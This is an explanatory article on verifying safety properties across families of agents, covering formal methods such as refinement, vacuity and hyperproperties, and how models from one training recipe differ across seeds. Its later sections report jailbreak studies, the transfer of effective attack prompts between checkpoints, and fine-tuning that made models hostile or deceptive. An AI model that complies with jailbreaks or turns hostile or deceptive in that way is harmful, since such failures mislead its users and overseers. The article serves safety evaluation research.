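# Verifying Safety Properties of Families of Agents

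## What does it mean to verify a family of agents?

Verifying a family of agents means establishing that a property, usually a safety property, holds for every agent that fits a description. The description can be an engineering specification, a theory of rational choice or a recipe for training a neural network, and it usually fits more than one agent. Unlike a test of one robot on a track, a proof that relies only on a robot's specification applies to every robot that meets the specification, including robots nobody has built.

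*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research programmes that aim for AI systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. A guaranteed probability requires information that a specification does not normally contain.

### Agents, policies and members

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) splits an agent into a goal, a memory, an interface (the actions it can take and the observations it can receive) and a policy generator, which works out courses of action at runtime. The useful object for verification is the policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a general form in which a situation is the whole history of actions and observations so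 far. In simpler models, a situation is just the present state. An agent that keeps revising its plans still has a policy in the general sense, because its next action depends on its history and perhaps on chance.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models the agent's surroundings. It consists of a set of states (one of which is the starting state), a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Modellers can add rewards if they need them. A policy fixes the agent's choices, so combining it with an MDP produces a Markov chain, which moves from state to state by chance alone. A program called a model checker can compute the probability that the chain ever reaches a given set of states, and a specification sets a threshold on that probability. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coffee-delivery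 robot on a slippery floor that must reach a desk with probability at least 0.99. A safety specification usually sets a maximum probability of reaching a bad state instead.

A family is the set of all agents that fit a given specification, theory or training process, and a member is one agent with nothing left open. An agent fits a specification if the specification allows all of its runs, a relation that computer scientists call refinement. Properties of a whole set of runs, such as not leaking a secret, need separate treatment. *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) gives the most concrete definition of a family, in which each open parameter has a finite set of possible values and picking one value per parameter yields a member. The number of members is the product of the sizes of these sets, so it grows exponentially with the number of open parameters.

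The open choices may also be in the agent's environment. Andriushchenko and colleagues vary the position of a chair in a room and call a policy robust if it meets the specification in every version of the room.

### Where families come from

The clearest examples of families arise by design, when a specification fixes some choices and leaves others to whoever builds or configures the system. Software product lines, where each product has its own selection of features, are one of the cases Češka and colleagues have in mind.

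Theories of rational agency can leave much of an agent's behavior unspecified. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments, weighting each environment by a prior probability. As Leike and Hutter point out, this does not define a single policy. Two actions can have the same expected reward. A more serious problem is that the prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, the reference computer for measuring how complex an environment is, and no one has found a principled way to choose it.

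They then show that, for any computable policy, some prior makes the agent follow that policy unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. The prior puts heavy weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. Following the policy never produces evidence against this belief, so the agent never corrects it. If the agent cares only about a finite number of steps, then for every policy there is a prior under which AIXI follows exactly that policy. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding a good exploration method to AIXI can reduce the damage from a bad prior.

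The outcome of training depends partly on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and the predictors may behave quite differently outside that distribution. Safety behaviour also varies with the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) reports that models' per-prompt non-refusal rates correlated at 0.984 when only the post-training seed differed and at 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed.

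### A robot with two open choices

Some families are small enough to list. Suppose a robot meets four kinds of situation, A, B, C and D, and either stops or goes in each. It always does the same thing in the same kind of situation. Engineers have tested it in A, where it stops, and in B, where it goes, so its behavior in those two is settled. Nobody has tested C or D, and no other requirement covers them. The robot could stop or go in each, so the family has four members.

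| Member | A | B | C | D | Stops in A | Does not go in both C and D | Stops in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | go | stop | stop | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | stop | go | stop | go | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | stop | go | go | stop | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | stop | go | go | go | yes | no | no |

Each additional open situation doubles the size of the family. A family with 20 open situations has 1,048,576 members. A computer that checks a thousand members a second would check them all in under 18 minutes, but with 60 open situations it would need more than 36 million years.

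### What one can claim

Let P be a property that a member either has or lacks. A universal guarantee is the claim that every member has P. This guarantee holds for "stops in A" because stopping in A is part of the family's definition. The proof does not require the list, and it would be just as easy with 60 open situations.

One can claim that some member of the family has P. For example, "stops in C" passes because members 1 and 2 stop in C. Such a claim is useful to a designer who can choose the member, but of little use to someone who must accept whichever member they get. Češka and colleagues treat this question separately from the larger problem of sorting the whole family into members that meet a specification and members that do not. Even the "some" question is NP-complete for their families, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case.

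One can also claim that most members have P, or that a member drawn by a stated process has P with probability at least 1 − *p*. Both claims depend on something beyond the family itself.

"Does not go in both C and D" holds for three of the four members, or 75 per cent, if each row of the table counts once. But the rows depend on how someone chose to describe the situations. If C is split into a daytime and a night-time version that the robot may treat differently, the list grows to eight members, and the share that stops in C both by day and by night is a quarter instead of a half. The problem is worse for neural networks, because many settings of the weights can produce the same policy, so counting weights and counting policies give different shares. And since weights are treated as continuous, there are infinitely many settings, and "most" is undefined without a measure. *Estimating the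 Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) can estimate that probability only relative to a Gaussian or uniform measure over the weights.

The probability that a robot has the property depends on how often the process that makes robots produces member 4, the only member that goes in both C and D. If C and D come out like two independent fair coin flips, this happens 25 per cent of the time. If training gives a robot a 0.9 chance of going in each situation, independently, the figure is 81 per cent, so only 19 per cent of robots have the property, although three of the four members do. If each is a fair flip but C and D always come out alike, perhaps because the robot treats them as the same sort of place, the figure is 50 per cent. The family and the count are the same in all three cases. The gap can be much larger with 20 open situations. Only one member out of 1,048,576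 fails "does not go in all 20", but a process that always produces robots that go in every open situation will produce that member every time.

Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, write the missing ingredient into the definition. They start from an MDP whose transition probabilities contain unknown parameters, and add a probability distribution ℙ over the values *u* of those parameters. The satisfaction probability is then

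*F* = ∫ *I*(*u*) dℙ(*u*),

where *I*(*u*) is 1 if the MDP with values *u* meets the specification and 0 if it does not. Take away ℙ and there is nothing to integrate against. Nobody needs to know ℙ exactly, as long as it is possible to draw samples from it.

The running example is a drone that carries a payload across a valley. One rare storm may make it impossible to guarantee success in all weather, and a proof that the drone succeeds in some weather is too weak to plan around. With historical weather data, we can ask a better question, which is whether the drone can meet its specification on at least 90 per cent of days. The specification is itself probabilistic. It requires the drone to arrive with at least a stated probability on a given day, and the 90 per cent is the share of days on which that requirement must hold.

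In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a different mixture of universal and probabilistic guarantees: a bound on the probability of an unsafe course of events that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions.

### Testing, proof and sound bounds

A test establishes what happens in the case tested. Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence slightly overstates his own view. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that the same Dijkstra essay accepts trying every input as a proof when there are finitely many. Running all four robots through C and D would therefore prove whatever the tester saw. Nobody can do that with 60 open situations, and in practice the tester often has one member of the family and no list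 of the others. Dalrymple similarly complains that finding a problem when evaluating an AI model is good evidence of a problem, but finding none gives very little confidence about prompts outside the test set. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by what they cover, from the inputs someone tried, through a stipulated distribution of inputs, to every possible value.

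A proof about a family relies on what all the members share, and it often gives a bound instead of a yes or no. A sound bound may be too wide, but it never leaves out a case that can occur. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, places sound bounds near the top of a scale of verification methods. The scale starts with no quantitative guarantee and moves up through ad hoc tests and automated searches for failures. At level 9 of 10, the true probability of failure is at most the stated figure, and a formal proof that this probability is zero counts as a special case. Level 10 adds only that humans can read and check the proof.

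All of this holds relative to a model of the world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a thousand steps with an error probability of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example of a sound bound that settles one question but not another. They merge a family of two MDPs into one model in which the controller can, at each step, use the behaviour of either. The merged model allows everything that either member allows, plus some things that neither does, so its maximum probability of reaching the target, 0.8, is at least as high as any member's. If the specification requires 0.9, this single calculation proves that no policy succeeds in either MDP. If it requires 0.5, the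 bound is inconclusive, even though success is possible in both. A finer analysis, in which an opponent picks the member at each step, guarantees a probability of 0.6 and so proves that the 0.5 requirement can be met in both MDPs.

### True guarantees that are useless

When a property doesn't hold for every member of a family, one can still obtain a universal guarantee by narrowing the family or weakening the property. For example, only two of the four robots stop in C. Fitting an interlock that forces a stop in C narrows the family because it excludes members 3 and 4. Alternatively, one can replace "stops in C" with a weaker property that all four robots already have.

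Narrowing the family and weakening the property can both be legitimate engineering, but either can produce a vacuous guarantee, one that is true but uninformative because its bound is too loose or no real agent meets its conditions. Suppose an engineer narrows the family to robots that stop in every situation. The family is then empty, because the robot goes in B, so any claim about all its members is true, including that they are safe. The weaker property "stops in at least one situation" holds for all four robots because they stop in A, but it leaves C and D as uncertain as before. A proof that the probability of failure is at most 1 is equally uninformative. The drone is an intermediate case. Leaving storms out of the family may make the universal claim provable, but the claim is then only as useful as the arrangements for keeping the drone on the ground during storms.

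The broader a family of agents is, the fewer properties can be proved about all its members. If every policy is AIXI's policy under some prior, a guarantee about behaviour that covers all priors has to hold for every policy, including dangerous ones, and no useful guarantee can do that. Foster sees a similar risk for agents built on language models. He defines a safety envelope as a set of safe states that the agent never leaves under any policy its generator may produce, and warns that verifying one directly may be intractable, "or achievable only vacuously".

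Hardware engineers have a test for one common form of the problem. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of chip designs, gives the standard example that "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system in which no request ever occurs. To detect this, a checker replaces the suspect part of the formula with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part did not affect the result. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites the experience of Beer and colleagues that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such a pass always points to a real fault in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

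Moon and Varshney encountered a case of this in software for AI agents. They had language models write formal specifications for the layer of code that carries out an agent's actions, and verified the results with a proof checker. In one set-up, the safety condition applied to the entries of a field that the generated model never wrote to. Because the field had no entries, the condition was true in every reachable state. The specification passed the proof checker and three quality gates, including a vacuity check aimed at a different part of the proof, even though nothing monitored the operations that mattered. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every safety condition has something to apply to in at least one reachable state. Most agents get less scrutiny than that. Commercial model checkers routinely look for vacuous passes, but according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), nothing equivalent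 exists for the hand-written checks that developers put around agents.

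## How much can models from the same training recipe differ?

A training recipe fixes the data, architecture, algorithm and training settings, but not the seed, which is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Each seed produces another member of the family. Members can differ even though they usually get nearly the same test scores.

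### Underspecification

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues argued against that habit. When a model does well in testing but badly in use, a common explanation is that the two goals conflict. As an example, they cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Because ink is good evidence of cancer in the training images, the classifier with the best test score must use it, and will do worse on patients whom no doctor has marked yet.

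D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different random starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The conflict view can explain the lower average but not the wider spread, because it implies that models from the same recipe should go wrong in the same way, since the data mislead them equally. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely correlated with accuracy on pixelated ones, so it couldn't have been used to pick out the robust models in advance.

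Their own explanation is underspecification, because the ordinary test does not select for models that cope with pixelation. (Bounding the whole set of near-optimal models is harder than sampling from it.) The two explanations call for different remedies. If test accuracy and good behaviour in use conflict, improving behaviour lowers test accuracy. If the recipe is only underspecified, it may already be able to produce a model that does well at both, and the developers need a further test or constraint to select it.

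D'Amour and colleagues call such further tests stress tests. A stress test can break results down by subgroup, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or alter single inputs to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. To run a test of the last kind, they pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then had each model compare sentences about "a doctor" or another profession with the same sentences about "a man" or "a woman". The models scored similarly on the task, between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

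Some apparent differences between models are only noise in the test. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to vary in how well they served different skin types, but small samples could explain the variation in three of the four types that D'Amour and colleagues checked. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a difference between speech recognition models that can't be explained this way. Six models trained with different seeds had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings from a familiar dataset, but differed by up to 8.57 points on an unfamiliar one.

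### Do two runs fail on the same prompts?

These experiments measured accuracy and bias, while Chang and colleagues studied how much refusal varies. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models, which came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 bodies of text that they call data recipes. They gave each base model the same post-training twice, once with each of two seeds. This produced 150 models of a billion parameters each, or six sampled members from each of 25 families.

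They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. For each model and prompt, they computed the failure rate, which is the share of responses that were not refusals. They then measured how strongly the failure rates of each pair of models correlate across the prompts. A correlation of 1 means that when one model's failure rate is higher on one prompt than on another, the other model's rate is also higher, by a proportional amount.

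Because responses are sampled at random, even a single model could answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a safety test with a single response per prompt misclassifies 7.6 per cent of prompts. Chang and colleagues estimated this noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, and corrected the correlations for it. The remaining disagreement should reflect differences between the models.

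| Models compared | Only the post-training seed differs | The pretraining seed differs |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 data recipes, 1B parameters | 0.984 | 0.811 |
| Main data recipe, 1B | 0.985 | 0.814 |
| Main data recipe, 300M | 0.981 | 0.770 |
| Main data recipe, 150M | 0.988 | 0.784 |

Two models that differ in both the pretraining run and the data recipe correlate at 0.779. Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. All 25 data recipes show the same ordering.

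Much of the 0.811 correlation arises because all the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and give in to the strongest attacks. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could separately estimate how strong each attack was and how hard each request was to refuse. After they subtracted both effects, the gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

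The weakest part of the study is the automatic judge that labelled the responses. It misses many refusals, putting the average non-refusal rate at 0.528 when an audit suggests 0.278. Repeating the same error on near-identical responses could inflate the agreement between copies of one run, so two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Their labels also showed a gap, of 0.156, though the 95 per cent interval was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. The gap hardly changed when other public safety data replaced the original set in post-training.

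### The same seed gives a different model

Models pretrained from the same seed can differ almost as much as models pretrained from different seeds. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the billion-parameter models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same data order. After post-training, models from these three runs correlated with each other at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run.

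The cause is that graphics processors don't always carry out their parallel calculations in the same order, which introduces tiny numerical differences that training amplifies. In a short trial, most of the weight tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) already differed after one training step. By the end of a full run, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94 per cent of the distance between the weights of two models with different seeds.

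Sharing only part of the seed's effects did not measurably change how strongly two runs correlated. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. These comparisons involve few runs, so they could have missed a small effect.

At least on ordinary hardware, verifiers need the finished weights to identify a member of the family, because the same recipe and seed can produce different weights. A developer who loses the weights and trains again from the same seed has a new model to test.

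### Why an average can hold still while failures move

Suppose two models each comply with 300 of 1,000 harmful prompts. Their average compliance rates are the same, but they could share all 300 failures or none. The average doesn't show which prompts each model complied with, so differences between runs can cancel out.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs on ordinary multiple-choice questions, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy hardly varied between runs of the same size, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs, both at the largest size, were outliers even in average accuracy. They were also the only runs in which the training loss had suddenly spiked.

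Differences on separate prompts cancel well only if they are independent. If a new run moved each prompt's non-refusal rate by about 20 points, up or down at random, the average over 3,212 prompts would move by about 20/√3,212, or a third of a point. In Chang and colleagues' data, a single model typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe, about ten times as far. The differences must therefore be partly shared across prompts, with some runs complying more often in general.

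Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' overall non-refusal rates by source. The data recipe accounts for 49 per cent, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. Roughly half the variance therefore comes from the run and the seed, whose effects nobody chooses on purpose. The intervals are wide (12 to 70 per cent for the data recipe, 16 to 59 per cent for the run), so the run may account for more of the variance than the data recipe.

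These shares are consistent with the correlations because they measure differences in the overall compliance rate, while the correlations measure how similar the pattern of failures is across prompts. A correlation doesn't change if one model complies ten points more often on every prompt. New data shift the overall rate most but alter the pattern only slightly more than a new run on the old data does. A new post-training seed affects the pattern even less than new data do, but it can still shift the overall rate.

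If someone compares two data recipes using one model from each, their conclusion about which recipe gives the lower non-refusal rate contradicts the six-model averages in 23.4 per cent of comparisons. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the typical error from 3.44 points to 1.99.

### Seeds after pretraining

Many developers fine-tune a finished model instead of pretraining their own, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same billion-parameter model with the same data and settings fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another.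 Still, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

Models trained to reason in Greek show a similar contrast. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a benchmark score with better training data, then retrained one configuration with only the random seed changed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. All three still reasoned in Greek throughout, a behavior they had taught directly, with tens of thousands of examples in the fine-tuning data.

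The three scores have a mean of 73.8, and no run came within two points of it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which small models trained on addition fall into two clusters. Models in one cluster can handle longer sums than they saw in training, and models in the other mostly can't. The mean score of such runs can be one that the recipe almost never produces.

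For safety, results that form two clusters across runs are worse than results spread broadly around the mean, because a method that works on average may fail completely in some runs. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a 120-billion-parameter model. They wanted to reward the model for dangerous advice in one context without making it dangerous elsewhere. Before reinforcement learning, in a stage they call midtraining, they trained it on documents in which AI systems behave unsafely only when a special marker is present. They included the marker during reinforcement learning and left it out of the tests.

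O'Brien and colleagues tried four collections of documents about unsafe behaviour. With the collection that combined three kinds of unsafe behaviour, misalignment stayed near the minimum in every seed. With each of the three narrower collections, it spread beyond the marked context in at least one seed. The same happened with the standard alternative, which tells the model during training that it is supposed to misbehave. They warn that their averaged curves hide this variation between seeds and direct readers to the individual runs. They consider the average representative for instruction following, which improved steadily in all runs.

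The combined collection's results are encouraging, but they cover only the seeds the team tried. The same team found the method ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and got mixed results on one with 550 billion parameters, so the result doesn't carry over consistently even to similar recipes.

### What a test of one checkpoint covers

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. If developers release the same checkpoint they test, variation between training runs does not weaken the test, though nobody can try every prompt. Variation becomes a problem when someone assumes the result holds for the recipe in general or for the next model. Chang and colleagues measured how much such results carry over.

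| Result on one checkpoint | New post-training seed | New pretraining run, same data | New run and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that succeeds at least nine times in ten does so on the other model too | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of the most effective tenth of prompts, as a share of their success on the first model | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| An attack method that leads another by 10 to 20 points falls behind it | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

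In the middle row, prompts that are very effective against one model remain, as a group, nearly as effective against a model from another run. A red team or an attacker that finds a broad weakness in one checkpoint has probably found one in models from other runs too. Details such as which method is best, or whether a particular prompt works reliably, carry over much less well. The pattern of failures is so specific to a run that Chang and colleagues could use the responses to 50 random prompts to match a model to its own pretraining run among 75 candidates 98 per cent of the time.

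If one checkpoint fails a test, that disproves a guarantee about every model from the recipe, but a pass supports only the claim that at least one model has the property. A tester needs several training runs to support a claim about most of the models, and sampling statistics determine how many. A pass from one run is especially weak evidence about prompts the model only narrowly refused, because small differences between runs can change whether a model refuses them.

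Further training can also make a test result out of date, even for a checkpoint that passed fairly. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining text. They then trained all six to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which the branches scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusal and general ability. After an identical round of training on human-style preferences, the branch whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text dropped 32.2 points on refusal, and the branch whose pretraining ended with text about safety dropped 24.0.

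The 8.2-point difference held up over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9. It has a cause that a developer can control, unlike seed noise. No test the researchers ran before the last stage of training detected it, so testing two checkpoints at one stage can't show that they will respond alike to the next stage.

### The largest models

Almost all the evidence about pretraining runs comes from small models, because pretraining takes so much computing time. The largest models Chang and colleagues pretrained had a billion parameters, and each rerun at that size took about 745 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, compared with about 30 to post-train a model. They knew of no earlier study at any size that repeated pretraining on the same data and then gave the resulting models the same safety training. They mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their initial weights,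 each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours on older A100s, but those models had not been trained to refuse requests.

Fine-tuning takes less compute, so the evidence there covers much larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, to write insecure code. Earlier work had found that this narrow training can make a model hostile or deceptive on unrelated topics. Each model was fine-tuned with two seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, scored 0.99 points worse than its control on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, and only the second result was statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two runs differ, so the count of three may overstate the effect of the seed. Still,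 a researcher who had run only the first seed would have missed the vulnerability that the second seed revealed.

Whether large models also differ less between pretraining runs is an open question. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives some reason to hope they do. It tracked how much next-word predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions drew closer together again, and this happened faster in larger models. The smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they began. If this trend continued, very large models from one recipe might end up almost alike.

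There are two reasons for caution. First, the largest model in that study had only 410 million parameters, and the copies came to agree on common words but ended up further apart on rare ones than they were at their random start. Jailbreak prompts are often strange pieces of text, so agreement on ordinary language may not extend to them. Second, Chang and colleagues found no steady trend with size. The correlation across pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion. Three points from one data recipe are too few to predict whether the correlation would be higher or lower in models hundreds of times larger. Settling the question would require at least two full pretraining runs of a large model, each followed by the same safety training.

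## Which properties does an agent inherit from the specification it meets?

A specification rules out some behaviour, while a training recipe places few limits on what its models will do. Some properties proved about a specification hold for every agent that meets it, but others may not. No such agent can take an action that the specification rules out, but some can leak a secret that the specification seems to protect.

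### Runs and refinement

A run, or trace, records one execution of a system as a sequence of states. Theorists usually treat runs as infinite, and if a system stops, they repeat its last state forever. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its possible runs are in that set. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Anyone with a log of a single run can check whether that run breaks the rule.

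A specification also amounts to a set of runs, the ones it allows, and an implementation refines it if all the implementation's runs are among them. (If the two describe the system in different detail, such as a queue and the array that stores it, a function first translates the implementation's runs into the specification's terms.) Let *I* be the implementation's runs, *S* the runs that the specification allows and *P* the acceptable runs. The proof that implementations inherit trace properties takes two lines:

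*I* ⊆ *S*, because the implementation refines the specification.

*S* ⊆ *P*, because the specification has the property, and therefore *I* ⊆ *P*.

The proof uses no other fact about the implementation, so the hard part is showing that *I* ⊆ *S*. A machine-checked proof of this inclusion exists for an agent framework, the software around a model, but the model's own runs are much harder to characterize.

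### Why an idle agent can pass

A safety property rules out some bad event. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this precise in *Defining Liveness*. If a run violates a safety property, it does so by some point in the run, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. It must be possible to continue any partial run in a way that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

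*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 requirements for systems in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to other agents and tools. One safety property is that the host never calls an outside agent or tool that has not passed validation, and one liveness property is that every user prompt eventually gets a response.

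A host that never does anything satisfies the safety property because it makes no calls. It violates the liveness property, but nobody could establish this by watching it, because a response might still come later. Alpern and Schneider write that a safety property "can never require that something happens sometime". It can, however, require that something happens by a deadline. "Every prompt gets a response within a minute" is a safety property, because once a minute has passed without a response, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The idle host violates this property.

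Liveness properties are trace properties, so the two-line proof also covers them, provided that *I* and *S* include infinite runs. But forward simulation, a common way of proving refinement, can overlook a system that gets stuck. The prover pairs each state of the implementation with a state of the specification, and shows that the specification can match every implementation step with zero or more steps that look the same from outside. Zero steps must be allowed because implementations do internal work that the specification leaves out, but this also allows an implementation to do internal work forever while the specification takes no steps.

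Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) give an example with a shared counter. Two threads must each add a number to the counter and return its old value. In the specification this takes one step, so both threads finish. In the implementation, a thread reads the counter, tries to store the new value and starts again if the store fails. The store operation they consider fails whenever the other thread has read the counter in the meantime. A scheduler that alternates the two threads' reads can therefore keep both retrying forever. A forward simulation still exists, because it matches the endless retries with no steps of the specification.

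They fix this by assigning a value to each state of the implementation and requiring the value to decrease whenever the specification stays in the same state. The values come from an ordering in which no sequence can decrease forever, so the implementation must eventually take a step that the specification can match.

### A specification that protects a secret and an implementation that leaks it

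Keeping a secret is different from avoiding a bad event. In Clarkson and Schneider's standard counterexample, a specification lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the bit is, so an observer who knows only the specification learns nothing about the bit from the output. Four deterministic implementations refine the specification.

| Implementation | Output if the bit is 0 | Output if the bit is 1 | What an observer who knows the implementation learns |
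|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Always outputs 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Copies the bit | 0 | 1 | The bit |
| Reverses the bit | 1 | 0 | The bit |

The specification allows every run of the copying system, so no log of a single run would show anything wrong. The system leaks the secret because it never outputs 1 when the bit is 0, or 0 when the bit is 1.

Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the system's set of runs is one of them. The two-line proof fails for hyperproperties because, even if *S* belongs to a hyperproperty **H** and *I* is a subset of *S*, *I* may not belong to **H**.

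Even an implementation that keeps all the specification's runs can leak secret information. Suppose a system outputs a secret bit 99 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. Both outputs are possible for either value of the bit, so the system passes any test that considers only which runs are possible. But an observer can guess the bit correctly almost every time. The requirement has to include probabilities to rule this out.

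### Which hyperproperties an implementation inherits

The hyperproperties that pass from specification to implementation are the subset-closed ones, meaning that if a set of runs has the property, so does every subset of it. All trace properties are subset-closed, because removing runs from a set of acceptable runs leaves only acceptable runs.

An agent also inherits observational determinism from any specification that has it. This property requires that if two runs look the same to a public observer at the start, they continue to look the same. A violation is a pair of runs, and removing runs can't create a new pair. The secret-bit specification lacks this property, because its output can vary between runs that start alike. A designer who required observational determinism would have to replace that specification with something like "always output 0", and every implementation of that is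 safe.

A similar condition can express robustness, which *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes as a guarantee that disturbances will not push a system far from its expected course. If the specification limits how far any disturbed run may deviate from any undisturbed one, its implementations stay within the same limit.

Verifiers can check conditions on pairs of runs by self-composition. They run two copies of the system side by side and treat them as one larger system, which turns the hyperproperty into an ordinary property of that system. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the method to a larger class of hyperproperties. Some violations can be detected only by comparing more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that has split a secret into *k* shares, all needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs a different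 share, no single run reveals the secret but *k* runs together do, so checking for this leak takes *k* copies.

Implementations can lose any hyperproperty that requires certain runs to exist. An example is generalized noninterference, a looser form of secrecy for systems whose public behaviour may vary. It requires that for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. The secret-bit specification satisfies this, but the copying system doesn't, because it has runs with bit 0 and output 0 and with bit 1 and output 1, but none with bit 0 and output 1.

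An average over all runs can also differ between a specification and its implementation. Suppose a specification allows a response after 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 3 seconds. The mean of these times is 0.9 seconds, which meets a one-second limit, but an implementation that always takes 3 seconds refines the specification and exceeds the limit. A requirement that the mean within each run stay under a second would be a trace property, which implementations would inherit.

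Guarantees that an option stays available can fail to carry over in the same way. Allegrini and colleagues require that a state in which the host replies to the user is always reachable. An implementation can remove every run that contains a reply and still refine a specification that allows replies without requiring them. Their model also lets users cancel a sub-task, and one of their safety properties requires a cancelled sub-task to stay cancelled. A system with no working cancel button satisfies this property vacuously, because no sub-task is ever cancelled.

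Requiring an implementation to inherit every hyperproperty of its specification *S* would defeat the purpose of a specification, which is to leave some choices to the implementer. "Having exactly the runs in *S*" is itself a hyperproperty, so the implementation would need every run that *S* allows. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) draw this conclusion for compilers in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*. A compiler that preserved all hyperproperties could not even replace a scheduler that picks threads arbitrarily with one that follows a fixed rule.

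### The stack that leaks

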